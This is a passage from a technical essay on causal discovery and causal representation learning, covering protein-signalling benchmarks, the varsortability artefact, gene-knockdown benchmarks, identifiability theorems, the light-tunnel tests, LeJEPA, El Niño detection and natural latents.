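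People can still misread the network's variables even when they are chosen in advance. "Raf" in the diagram means Raf with a phosphate group at one site. The protein PKC also influences Mek through Raf with phosphate groups at two other sites, which the antibody doesn't detect, so the network has an arrow straight from PKC to Mek. That arrow is correct for the measured quantities, but someone who took "Raf" to mean the whole protein would wrongly conclude that PKC also influences Mek without going through Raf.

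### Disputes over the answer key

The Sachs data became a standard test for new methods, partly because they include interventions. But researchers don't agree on the correct network. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists 17 arrows, *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* counts 18 well-established interactions, and *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses a version with 20. The last paper also mentions several controversies about the data: the chemicals may have acted on more than their targets, there may be loops and hidden common causes, and the consensus network doesn't fit all of the measurements.

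Part of the trouble may be that no single correct network exists. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* reports that the effects of inhibiting a molecule depended on the cells' biological background. A consensus network that biologists assembled from many cell types could therefore be wrong about any one type.

The benefit of the interventions is also in some doubt. In *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning*, a different method did no better on the Sachs data when it could use the cells with interventions. The paper attributes this to the way the chemicals work. The drug that blocks Mek, for example, stops Mek from activating Erk, but the antibody measures whether Mek itself carries phosphate groups. So the drug disables an arrow leading out of Mek instead of setting the measured variable to a chosen value, as do(X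 = x) would. An algorithm that treats the drug as a textbook intervention therefore relies on a false assumption about the experiment.

### When a simulation gives away the answer

Since the correct network is so uncertain for real data, most researchers test their methods on simulated data, where they know every arrow because they specified the network themselves. Reisach and colleagues found a serious problem with this practice.

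Suppose A causes B through the equation B = 1.5A + noise, and that A and the noise each have a variance of 1. The variance of B is then 1.5² + 1, or 3.25. Variances tend to grow along the arrows because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds some of its own. Reisach and colleagues measure this pattern with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they started from (ties count as half). It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which used common settings for linear models.

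Someone who knew this could score well without a real method for finding causes. The researchers wrote a deliberately simple program, sortnregress, that sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. On these benchmarks it did as well as the best methods, including NOTEARS, which looks for the loop-free network with the smallest squared prediction error and which many later methods build on. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and a related method recovered neither the true network nor its equivalence class.

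The trick is fragile because variance depends on the unit of measurement. If someone records A in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance rises from 1 to 100, and a method that relies on variances will give B as the cause of A. The PC algorithm doesn't have this weakness, since a change of units doesn't make two variables independent. The broader lesson for the field was that a method can do very well in tests by exploiting a regularity its designers never noticed, and the score won't show that this has happened.

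### Hundreds of gene knockdowns

Gene editing now allows far more interventions than Sachs and colleagues could run. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from experiments on two lines of human cells, with about 163,000 cells in each. The experimenters reduced the activity of 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other, and left about 11,000 cells of each line unaltered.

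Nobody knows the true network for these genes, so the benchmark evaluates methods using databases of known interactions and two statistical scores. One score measures how much a predicted effect shifts when experimenters suppress its predicted cause. The other estimates how often a method misses a real influence, by checking pairs of genes with no causal path between them in the predicted network.

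In theory, methods that use the interventions should have a large advantage, because the data rule out most of the equivalence class. Chevalley and colleagues found no such advantage overall. One standard method, GIES, did no better than GES, the version of it that ignores interventions. First place went to GRNBoost, which isn't based on causal theory, for one cell line and to sortnregress for the other. (One method that does use interventions, DCDI-G, came second and third.)

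I would not conclude from this that interventions are uninformative.

Most of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers split the genes into groups and ran each group separately. Any gene outside a group could then be a hidden common cause of genes inside it. Real cells also have feedback loops, which most of the methods rule out. The results show that these algorithms failed to use the information under these conditions. *The CausalBench Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of a later contest based on the benchmark significantly improved on the earlier methods.

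Mean Difference, one of the top performers, is a simple method. For each pair of genes, it compares the average activity of the second gene in cells where experimenters suppressed the first with its average in untouched cells. Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested it against five other methods. On clean simulated data with ten genes, two sophisticated causal methods did better, scoring 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1 to Mean Difference's 0.80. On simulations with 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best.

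Mean Difference also tended to score highest on a real experiment with melanoma cells, partly because the main scores reward a network for pointing to genes that change after a knockdown, which is what Mean Difference measures. It cannot tell a direct effect from one that passes through other genes. Someone who only wants to know what suppressing a gene will do may not need that distinction, but a causal network is supposed to provide it. The methods also agreed very little with one another, which is more worrying. When Sprengel and Velten ran them on all 221 usable genes, no two predicted networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows.

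One way to get more interventions is to simulate them with a neural network that has learned how cells respond. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran four causal discovery algorithms on the predictions of four such models. The models exaggerated the effects of the interventions, which made the algorithms worse at recovering the causal network.

### Pretrained models and the latest tests

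Several recent methods are neural networks trained on many simulated systems whose causal arrows are known. Given a new table of data, they produce a causal network in one pass. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these methods with ten older ones and a crude control that regresses the variables on one another in a random order. The comparison used 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real datasets, including the Sachs data. Its main score, F1, is high only if a method finds most of the true arrows and adds few false ones.

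On the standard simulations, a pretrained model called FoundCause had the highest score, 0.62, when it had only passive data. The PC algorithm scored 0.31, barely above the control's 0.28, although it made far fewer errors in total. FoundCause did about as well on simulations of realistic processes, such as the spread of wildfire smoke into homes. On the real datasets it scored 0.21, while a different pretrained model had the best score without interventions, 0.39.

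Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't look like a remedy. In simulations with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Using interventions on the seven real datasets that include them improved four methods, hardly changed two and made one worse. The highest average score on those datasets was 0.46.

Even deciding which of two real variables is the cause remains difficult. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that two specialised methods were right for 60% of the pairs in a standard collection of real cause-and-effect pairs, or about 70% when some pairs were given more weight. Guessing would be right half the time.

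Results in finance are similar. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, examined company records that include 71 kinds of action. Carefully tuned discovery methods did worse than a simple time-lagged correlation between pairs of variables at ranking the possible effects of each action, and no better at ranking the possible causes of each outcome. The team also found that extreme values were common, revenue moved almost like a random walk, and 40 of the 71 actions were too rare to reveal an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. An analyst can check for such problems before running any discovery method, which seems more useful than learning afterwards only that some assumption failed.

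The low scores on real data also need some caution. Li and colleagues note that the reference networks in their real datasets come from experts or earlier experiments, and that nobody has independently verified them as the unique true answer. A method may therefore lose points for a correct arrow if the reference network is wrong. To tell a method's mistakes from errors in the reference network, researchers need a real system whose causal links are known because people built it.

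## A light tunnel and a camera: recovering the variables from images

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two computer-controlled devices for testing algorithms, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel (*The Causal Chambers*, 2024). The light tunnel has a lamp at one end, with separate settings for red, green and blue, and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarising filters on rotating frames, set at angles θ_1 and θ_2. The amount of light that gets through is roughly proportional to cos²(θ_1 − θ_2), so filters 60 degrees apart let through about a quarter as much light as aligned filters, and filters at right angles let through almost none. Sensors measure the brightness along the tunnel, and the device can take tens of thousands of images a day without supervision.

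The builders know the causal network partly from physics and partly from randomised experiments. They may have missed very small effects, but the lamp's red setting certainly affects the images, so if a method can't find it, the method is at fault.

Experiments with the devices also show why the causal variables are useful. The team fitted several simple models to predict one light sensor's reading. Models that used many of the other measurements were more accurate under the original conditions, but did worse after interventions on those measurements. The model that used only the lamp settings, which cause the sensor's reading, was the most stable.

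That comparison used named variables. The harder task is for an algorithm to recover the lamp and filter settings from the camera's images alone. Whether this is possible in principle depends on identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one model, up to harmless differences.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose the experimenters vary only the red and green light, and draw each brightness independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Call the two values r and g, and rescale them so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

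p(r, g) = (1/2π) exp(−(r² + g²)/2).

This depends only on r² + g², the squared distance from the centre. A scatter plot of the two values is a round cloud, which looks the same after a turn through any angle. A turn of 45 degrees gives two new variables:

a = (r + g)/√2 and b = (g − r)/√2.

Here a is the overall brightness and b is how much the green exceeds the red. They are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A rival model can take a and b as its basic variables, compute r and g from them, and form the image as the real tunnel does. This model produces every image exactly as often as the true model does, and so do the rival models for all the other angles. The models differ only in their predictions about interventions. Turning up the red light changes only r in the true model, but it changes both a and b in this rival.

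If the images are a linear mixture of the variables, a rotation of the variables is undetectable only when they are Gaussian. Two variables with uniform distributions, for instance, fill a square, and a rotated square is easy to tell from the original. But if the mixture can be nonlinear, a rival model can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the cloud, and then undo the stretching. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent variables cannot in general be recovered from nonlinear mixtures. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for "disentanglement", which means learning separate, meaningful factors from unlabelled data. An algorithm may still find the right variables, but only because of assumptions built into it, since other variables fit the data equally well.

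Causal relations between the variables add another ambiguity, as von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. If the experimenters program the green light's brightness to equal the red light's plus a random amount, the true network has an arrow from red to green. Another model can fit the images equally well using the red light's brightness and the random amount as its variables. That model has no arrow, because its two variables are independent.

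### What extra information can do

Changes over time can rule out some of the rivals. Suppose the images form a video in which red drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while green flickers, with a correlation of 0.1. The turned variables a and b are still independent within each frame, but a in one frame has a correlation of −0.4 with b in the next. Anyone who knows that the true variables evolve independently can therefore reject a and b. This works only because red and green change at different speeds. If both had a correlation of 0.9 between frames, a and b would also evolve independently.

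A second view of the same scene can also help. If a sensor in the tunnel responds only to red light, any information its readings share with the images must come from the red light. Brehmer and colleagues used paired samples from before and after an intervention, which help in a related way because the two samples differ only in what the intervention changed.

Interventions on single variables don't need matched pairs of images. Suppose the experimenters take a second batch of images with the spread of red doubled and green as before. Only the distribution of r changes, and r and g are still independent. The distributions of both a and b change, and the two now have a correlation of −0.6. A learner that looks for variables that interventions change one at a time will choose r and g.

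### A theorem about interventions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem for any number of variables. The latent variables V_1, …, V_n form a causal network, and a function f turns them into images. Neither the causal mechanisms nor f has to take any particular form, such as a linear one. The main assumptions are:

- The learner knows n, the number of variables.
- The network has no loops and no hidden confounders, and faithfulness holds.
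- The function f is smooth, adds no noise, and has a smooth inverse, so no two settings of the variables give the same image.
- The learner has several datasets, called environments. They share the same f and the same causal mechanisms, except where an intervention has replaced one.
- Each intervention acts on one variable and is "perfect", which means that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes.
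- Every variable has at least one pair of environments in which interventions draw its value from two different distributions. The learner knows which environments form a pair but doesn't know which variable the pair is about.

Under these conditions, any model of this kind that reproduces the distribution of images in every environment has the right variables and arrows. However, the variables may be in a different order, and each may be on a different, possibly nonlinear, scale. This is like having a set of accurate instruments without knowing their names or units. The researchers also proved that no further data from interventions could remove these ambiguities.

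The pairs help because of a cancellation. The density of an image x in an environment e is the density of the corresponding values v, multiplied by a factor that comes from f and is the same in every environment. The density of v is itself a product with one term for each variable given its causes. If the environments e and e′ both intervene on V_i, all the other terms are the same in both, so

p^e(x) / p^e′(x) = p_i^e(v_i) / p_i^e′(v_i).

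The left side can be estimated from images alone, and the right side depends only on V_i. Suppose one batch of tunnel images is taken with mostly bright red light and another with mostly dim red light. How much more common an image is in the first batch than in the second then depends only on the red setting, not on the green light or the filters. Doing this for all five tunnel settings requires at least ten environments.

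The terms wouldn't cancel as neatly if we compared an intervention with passive data, because in the passive data the term for V_i also involves its causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues have a theorem that needs only passive data and one intervention per variable, but it covers just two variables and assumes that certain coincidences between the distributions don't occur.

Perfect interventions on single variables are hard to achieve outside a laboratory. Many techniques for changing a gene's activity, for example, weaken the influence of its usual causes without removing it. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie et al., 2025) proves a theorem that allows such "soft" interventions, even when several variables change at once and the learner isn't told which ones. The theorem requires that the causes combine with Gaussian noise in a restricted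 way, such as by addition, and that the environments differ in many ways. Under these conditions, even two variables joined by one arrow need at least eight environments.

The theorem still guarantees that the learner can recover every arrow, but the variables may be separated less cleanly. Each learned variable may mix the true variable with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. If red influences green and green influences nothing else, the learner can recover red cleanly, but its "green" may contain some red. Someone who wants to protect only the green light would then be relying on the wrong quantity.

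### The test in the tunnel

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used the light tunnel to test whether methods based on such theorems work on real images. The variables to recover were the three lamp settings and the two filter angles. As far as image formation goes, this should be an easy case. A small neural network can simulate the images quite realistically, and an ordinary network trained on labelled images can reliably recover all five settings, so the images contain the necessary information.

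Researchers usually test new methods on simulated data that they generated to fit the method's own assumptions. The tunnel keeps part of that advantage because a computer controls the lamp and the filters, so the team could choose the settings according to whatever causal network each method assumes. Only the step from settings to images was outside the team's control. To see how much that step mattered, they ran every method again on noise-free data from a simulator of the tunnel.

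They tested one method from each of three families, using the original code where they could.

| Method | Extra information it received | Result on real data | Result on simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | One batch of images for an intervention on each variable, plus a passive batch | Failed | Recovered the variables and network fairly well |
| Multiview | Sensor readings as further views of the same scene | Recovered the lamp colours but not the filter angles | About the same |
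| CITRIS | A video, with a record of which variable each intervention changed | Failed | Failed |

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 60,000 images. The main score was the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each learned variable with one true variable and averages the strength of the correlations, so perfect recovery scores 1. The method scored 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. Its average number of errors in the causal network rose from 2 to 7.6, and five runs from different random starting points produced very different networks.

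Gamella and colleagues attribute this failure to noise in the images. The lamp dims by flickering on and off about 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera in complicated ways. The camera also adds noise of its own. The strength of the noise depends on the filter angles, so it isn't simply added to a clean image. Both the contrastive method's implementation and the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no noise. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method has to detect the traces interventions leave in its learned variables, and that noise may make these traces too faint.

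The multiview method, which is meant to find what two views have in common, gave a stranger result. When one view was the image and the other was a group of sensors near the lamp, it recovered red, green and blue, even though those sensors can give similar readings for different colours, which violates an assumption of the theory. When the other view was a sensor that reports a filter's angle almost perfectly, it failed to recover the angle. The part of the method that processed the sensor readings had learned to extract the angle, but the part that processed images had not.

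The researchers suggest that the lamp's colours may be easier to recover because a digital image stores red, green and blue separately. The filter angles show up only in the overall dimming, slight colour shifts and a halo of reflections around the edge. A network with the same design could find the angles if it had labels, so the difficulty seems to lie in learning without labels.

CITRIS, a method by Lippe and colleagues, was supposed to learn a separate group of variables for each setting. On real images, each group explained on average only 9% of the variation in its own setting, while the largest figure for a wrong setting was 62%. On simulated images, the figures were 12% and 64%. The researchers who ran the test couldn't explain the result. They had left out a step of the original procedure that uses the true settings to choose between versions of the model, because nobody would have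 those settings in practice.

The test gives clear evidence of a gap between clean and noisy images only for the contrastive method. The other two methods did about as badly in the simulator, and their failures may come from the training procedure, the design of the networks or too little data. A simple mistake seems unlikely, because the team had reproduced experiments from the original papers, searched widely for good settings and asked two of the methods' inventors for help. But the team tested only three methods and favoured those with available code.

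Locatello and colleagues discussed the work with the team and prompted some corrections. The revised paper makes clearer that different settings give different images. If they didn't, no method could tell the settings apart and the test would be unfair. The revision also corrects a statement about the multiview score, but the conclusion is unchanged.

*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same published recordings to predict a light sensor's reading from the red setting, with the filter angles hidden. It works with named settings and readings, so it doesn't attempt to recover the variables from images, which is where the three methods failed.

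### Knowing the state without separating the variables

*CausalVerse* (2025) tests current methods on realistic simulated scenes, such as a ball on a slope. On three image scenes that did not meet the methods' assumptions, every method had an average correlation score below 0.6. Several scored much higher on R², which here measures how much of the variation in the true variables can be explained by all the learned variables together. One multiview method scored 0.84 on R² and 0.40 on correlation.

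The two scores can differ widely, as they do for the turned variables in the Gaussian example. R² is 1 because r and g can be calculated exactly from a and b, but each turned variable has a correlation of only 0.71 with either of the originals. Researchers call success on R² block-wise recovery and success on correlation coordinate-wise recovery. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap on *CausalVerse*, where one method scored 0.92 for R² and 0.36 for correlation. The correlation score can exaggerate the problem, since it also falls when a learned variable is a curved function of the right one, which the theorems allow.

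Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, got close to perfect block-wise recovery from simulated videos. They trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, froze it, and then trained a small network on top of it that uses time or other side information to find better variables. The results below are for the version that learns from how the data change over time. The last column is the F1 score for arrows from one moment to the next.

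| Simulated system | R² | Correlation score | Arrow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling body | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Robotics scenes | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The encouraging arrow scores depend on information that would not be available for an unfamiliar system. Sandilya and colleagues lined up the learned variables with the known true state before looking for arrows, and gave each method the number of causes of every variable. The perfect score for the falling body is therefore evidence that the learned variables contain the information needed to find the network, but not that anyone could have found it from the videos alone. An older method, iVAE, did about as well on all three systems, so the good scores were probably not due to the diffusion model.

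The walking robot is a more direct test because the researchers could change its commands and compare the model's predictions with what happened in the simulator. When they told the robot to step sideways or backwards, the model predicted the right direction and much of the later motion, but underestimated the immediate response. The predictions again relied on translating the learned variables into the known physical state.

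### When a self-supervised predictor finds the true state

Another 2026 result concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which many researchers hope will produce world models. A JEPA turns each image into a list of numbers and learns to produce similar lists for related images, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training can fail if the network gives every image the same list. LeJEPA prevents this by also requiring the lists, taken together, to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

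Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that in one kind of world this is enough. The world has N independent Gaussian variables z, which change between two views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Let h(z) be the list that the network produces when the true state is z. Among all functions h with the required Gaussian distribution, those that minimise the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² are exactly the ones of the form h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

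The proof compares how strongly different functions of z correlate between one view and the next. Any function can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. In this world, the correlation between views is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part. With ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any nonlinearity in the learned variables therefore lowers their correlation between views, so the best possible network learns variables that are linear in z.

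The remaining rotation is the same one that makes unlabelled images ambiguous. Temporal information doesn't remove it here because every variable has the same ρ, as when red and green lights change at the same speed. So LeJEPA could learn "overall brightness" and "green minus red" instead of the two lamp settings and still be at its optimum.

In a second theorem, Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, only Gaussian ones guarantee that the learned variables will be a linear function of the true ones. The guarantee weakens gradually when training falls slightly short of the optimum. In simulations that met the assumptions, R² stayed above 0.999 with as many as 2,048 variables.

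The researchers then tried images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. When the images came from an arm that had learned to reach for targets, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the learned variables. In the other direction, the learned variables explained about 80% of the variation in each angle at the best spacing between frames. With adjacent frames, they explained 71% for one joint and none for the other.

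Part of the reason may be that one joint moved more slowly than the other. Between frames two steps apart, the correlation was 0.999 for the slow joint's angle and 0.996 for the fast joint's. If the angles were Gaussian, a quadratic function of the slow joint's angle would have a correlation of 0.999², or about 0.998, which is still higher than the fast joint's. Training could therefore favor describing the slow joint twice and ignoring the fast one.

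The reaching data broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the failure can't be attributed to goal-directed behaviour alone. But such behaviour tends to break those assumptions, because an agent that is good at a task spends most of its time in a small set of useful positions. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something closer to random exploration. That is practical for a robot arm in a simulator, but much less practical for a system that learns from videos of people, because people nearly always act with a goal.

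### What a recovered state leaves undone

A method can recover the state without finding a causal network. LeJEPA's theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent and that none affects how another evolves, so the worlds it covers have no arrows between different variables. Kori and Russo point out that such methods don't by themselves specify the causal variables, their mechanisms or the targets of interventions. Klindt and colleagues agree that a system would still have to learn the effects of actions. They suggest that actions might supply the missing information by serving as interventions on the latent variables.

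The leftover rotation matters more for people than for some planners. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner can plan equally well in rotated variables if rotation doesn't change its cost function. Their example is a planner that has to reach a given state by the shortest path. But an instruction such as "keep the red light dim" refers to one particular direction among the variables, so the planner has to identify that direction to follow it.

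If the learned variables are an exact rotation of the true ones, five images with accurate labels for all the settings would generally be enough to work out the rotation for the light tunnel. But the labels have to describe the right variables, as with the strawberry. Someone who labelled the images by eye would describe the light after the filters had dimmed and tinted it, so their "red" would be the red at the camera, which is further down the causal chain than the lamp.

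*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes treating learned variables as proxy measurements of the true causes. This seems a sensible way to judge them, because an imperfect measurement can be good enough for one question and misleading for another. A learned "green" that contains some red may predict brightness very well but still mispredict the effect of changing only the green light.

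A model can also leave out a variable. Most of the theorems assume that the number of variables is known, and Klindt and colleagues tested what happens when that number is wrong. When the network had fewer than eight learned variables to represent eight true ones, it kept some of the true variables almost intact and largely lost the rest. Nothing in the training objective would make it keep the ones people care about. Learning too many variables was safer, and the spread of the learned values then showed roughly how many were needed.

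The light tunnel's variables were known in advance, since each one has its own lamp control or motor. But the pixels of a satellite image of the ocean reflect an enormous number of physical quantities, and a learner has to decide which summaries of them to treat as variables.

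## El Niño in weather maps: when a learned variable matches a human concept

Every few years, the surface of the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm along the equator, which changes rainfall and fishing in many parts of the world. This is called El Niño, and its cold counterpart is La Niña. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) tested whether an algorithm could find both states in maps of wind and temperature without being told when they had occurred.

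El Niño is a macro-variable state because it summarizes a huge number of physical details. The US weather agency, NOAA, declares an El Niño when the three-month average temperature in one region of the Pacific is more than 0.5°C above normal. There are many other ways to summarize the same ocean, but most would be useless.

### What makes a summary causal

The algorithm builds on an idea that Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed for images. Suppose an image I may influence some behaviour T, such as whether a neuron fires. They sort the possible images into groups in two ways. Images i and j are in the same observational group if

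P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j),

so that seeing either one gives the same prediction. They are in the same causal group if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)),

where man(I = i) is an intervention that changes the pixels to those of image i. The causal macro-variable is the label of an image's causal group. It ignores every difference between images that has no effect on T.

Their main example uses black-and-white images that may contain horizontal and vertical bars. One hidden coin toss decides whether the image has a vertical bar, and also makes T more likely by a separate route. A second hidden coin toss decides whether the image has a horizontal bar, and that bar itself makes T more likely. Suppose the chance of T is 10%, plus 40 percentage points if there is a horizontal bar, plus 30 points if the first coin came up heads.

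| Image | Chance of T after seeing the image | Chance of T after someone creates it |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical bar only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal bar only | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 65% |

Drawing a vertical bar doesn't change the coin, so the right-hand column depends only on the horizontal bar. There are four observational groups but only two causal groups, each made up of two whole observational groups. Chalupka and colleagues proved that causal groups almost always result from merging observational ones in this way, a result called the Causal Coarsening Theorem.

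This saves many experiments. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10^30 possible versions, too many to test. But an ordinary classifier can learn the four observational groups from passive data, and an experimenter then has to test only one image from each group.

"Almost always" excludes exact coincidences, much as faithfulness excludes the sprinkler that exactly cancels the rain. If the hidden coin also added 40 points, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have a 50% chance of T. They would fall into one group in passive data, although creating the first kind gives a 30% chance of T and creating the second gives 70%. The theorem also assumes that T comes after the image and isn't shown in it.

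*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the method to effects that, like a temperature map, also need summarising. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

### From maps to four kinds of ocean

The weather data run from 1979 to 2014 and cover a band of the Pacific within ten degrees of the equator. They consist of 13,140 maps of the average west-to-east wind over a week and 13,140 matching maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 495 grid points. The algorithm treats the wind as the possible cause and works as follows:

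1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. Sort the wind maps into four groups by the network's predictions. Two wind maps that look quite different go into the same group if the network predicts similar temperatures for both.
3. Take each temperature map and look at the temperature maps that occurred with each wind group in turn. Measure how far away its near neighbours are. If they are close, temperatures like these are common with that kind of wind. This gives four numbers for every temperature map.
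4. Sort the temperature maps into four groups by those four numbers.

Step 2 is a shortcut because the network predicts only the average temperature map. Two kinds of wind could produce the same average but different spreads around it. Chalupka and colleagues thought this was less of a risk than estimating the full distribution of such large maps.

The researchers looked at the resulting groups and then named them. The table gives the chance of each temperature group for each kind of wind. Wind directions are relative to the average.

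| Wind | Cold | La Niña | Warm | El Niño |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Westerly along the equator | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 1/4 | about 2/3 | 0 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

To check the names, they compared each map's temperature in NOAA's region with the normal for that week of the year. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño group were more than 0.5°C above normal, and about 25% were more than 1.5°C above, the threshold for a strong episode. In the La Niña group, about 85% were more than 0.5°C below normal, and about half were more than 1.5°C below. These figures measure how pure the groups are, so the El Niño group could score well even if many El Niño weeks had ended up in other groups.

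The match also held with more than four groups. Purity stayed high and rose slowly as the number of groups increased, apparently because the algorithm was splitting the El Niño and La Niña groups into finer ones. With only two or three groups, the algorithm could not separate El Niño and La Niña from other patterns.

Two comparisons help explain why it worked. A standard method that grouped maps by how similar they looked never achieved higher purity, even with 16 groups. And when the researchers shuffled the dates, so that winds were no longer paired with the right temperatures, no group contained a large share of El Niño or La Niña maps. So El Niño stands out in these data more for how its temperatures relate to the wind than for how the maps look.

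### What the weather data could not prove

The groups are observational, because nobody changed the wind. Chalupka and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the winds in one group cause El Niño. Wind affects the temperature of the sea, but the sea also affects the wind by changing the air pressure, and the Causal Coarsening Theorem covers only systems without such feedback. Even if the theorem did apply, researchers would still need some experiments to find out which wind groups differ in their effects. Chalupka and colleagues suggested switching the wind from one group to another in a detailed climate model and checking whether El Niño became more likely.

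Although the algorithm is called unsupervised, people also helped it by choosing the stretch of ocean, the two quantities and the number of groups, and by pairing winds with temperatures from the same week. The maps came from a "reanalysis", in which a climate model is fitted to the available measurements and fills in the gaps, so human knowledge of physics had already shaped the data.

The final step, recognising the groups, relied on climate scientists' existing definition of El Niño. If the algorithm had found something nobody knew about, the researchers would have had to work out what it meant from a numbered group and an average map. The definition of El Niño has also changed over the years, and some climate scientists think it covers several distinct phenomena.

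### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One successful match isn't enough to estimate how common such matches are. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that they should be common. According to this hypothesis, the physical world can be summarised well by relatively few high-level variables, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones, and ordinary human concepts are among them. If this is true, the pointers problem would be easier, because an AI's model would contain counterparts of many things people care about.

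John Wentworth is the hypothesis's main proponent. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, he describes abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured. The claim that a mind's internal organisation will come to reflect this structure is separate and could be false.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. Suppose we split some observations into two parts, X_1 and X_2. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent once Λ is known:

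P(X_1, X_2 | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) P(X_2 | Λ).

The other is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, or nearly enough:

H(Λ | X_1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X_2) ≤ ε.

Here H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit before we see it and 0 bits after.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any small region gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. If we know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give us almost no further information about those in a distant region, so temperature also mediates.

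### Two thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, where any bias from 0% to 100% heads is equally likely. Let X_1 be the first thousand flips and X_2 the second thousand. If X_1 contains 620 heads, we should expect about 620 in X_2. But someone who knows the bias learns nothing about X_2 from X_1, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately. If p is the coin's true chance of heads, the share of heads in one half differs from p by a typical amount of

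√(p(1 − p)/1000),

or about 1.6 percentage points for a nearly fair coin. Either half therefore gives a good estimate, but no number of flips gives the bias to the last decimal place. To meet the condition as written, we have to round.

Rounding the bias makes mediation worse. Suppose we sort the possible biases into ten equal bands, such as 60–70% heads. On average, one half of the flips leaves about 0.3 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the band. But the band explains only about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits of information that the two halves share, because coins with biases of 61% and 69% give noticeably different results. Narrower bands would explain more but be harder to determine. Even in this simple case, no rounded version of the bias satisfies both conditions perfectly.

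### Translating between two models

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may have completely different latent variables. It assumes that

- both agents make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2;
- they agree on how to split the observations into these two parts;
- each agent's latent variable makes the parts independent.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

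Bob's latent variable makes the two parts independent, so it must capture everything they have in common. If Alice's variable can be worked out from either part alone, it belongs to what they have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is a function of any latent variable Bob could choose. Bob could choose X_1, because the two parts are independent once X_1 is known, so Alice's variable must be a function of X_1. He could also choose X_2, so Alice's variable must be a function of X_2 as well, which is the redundancy condition.

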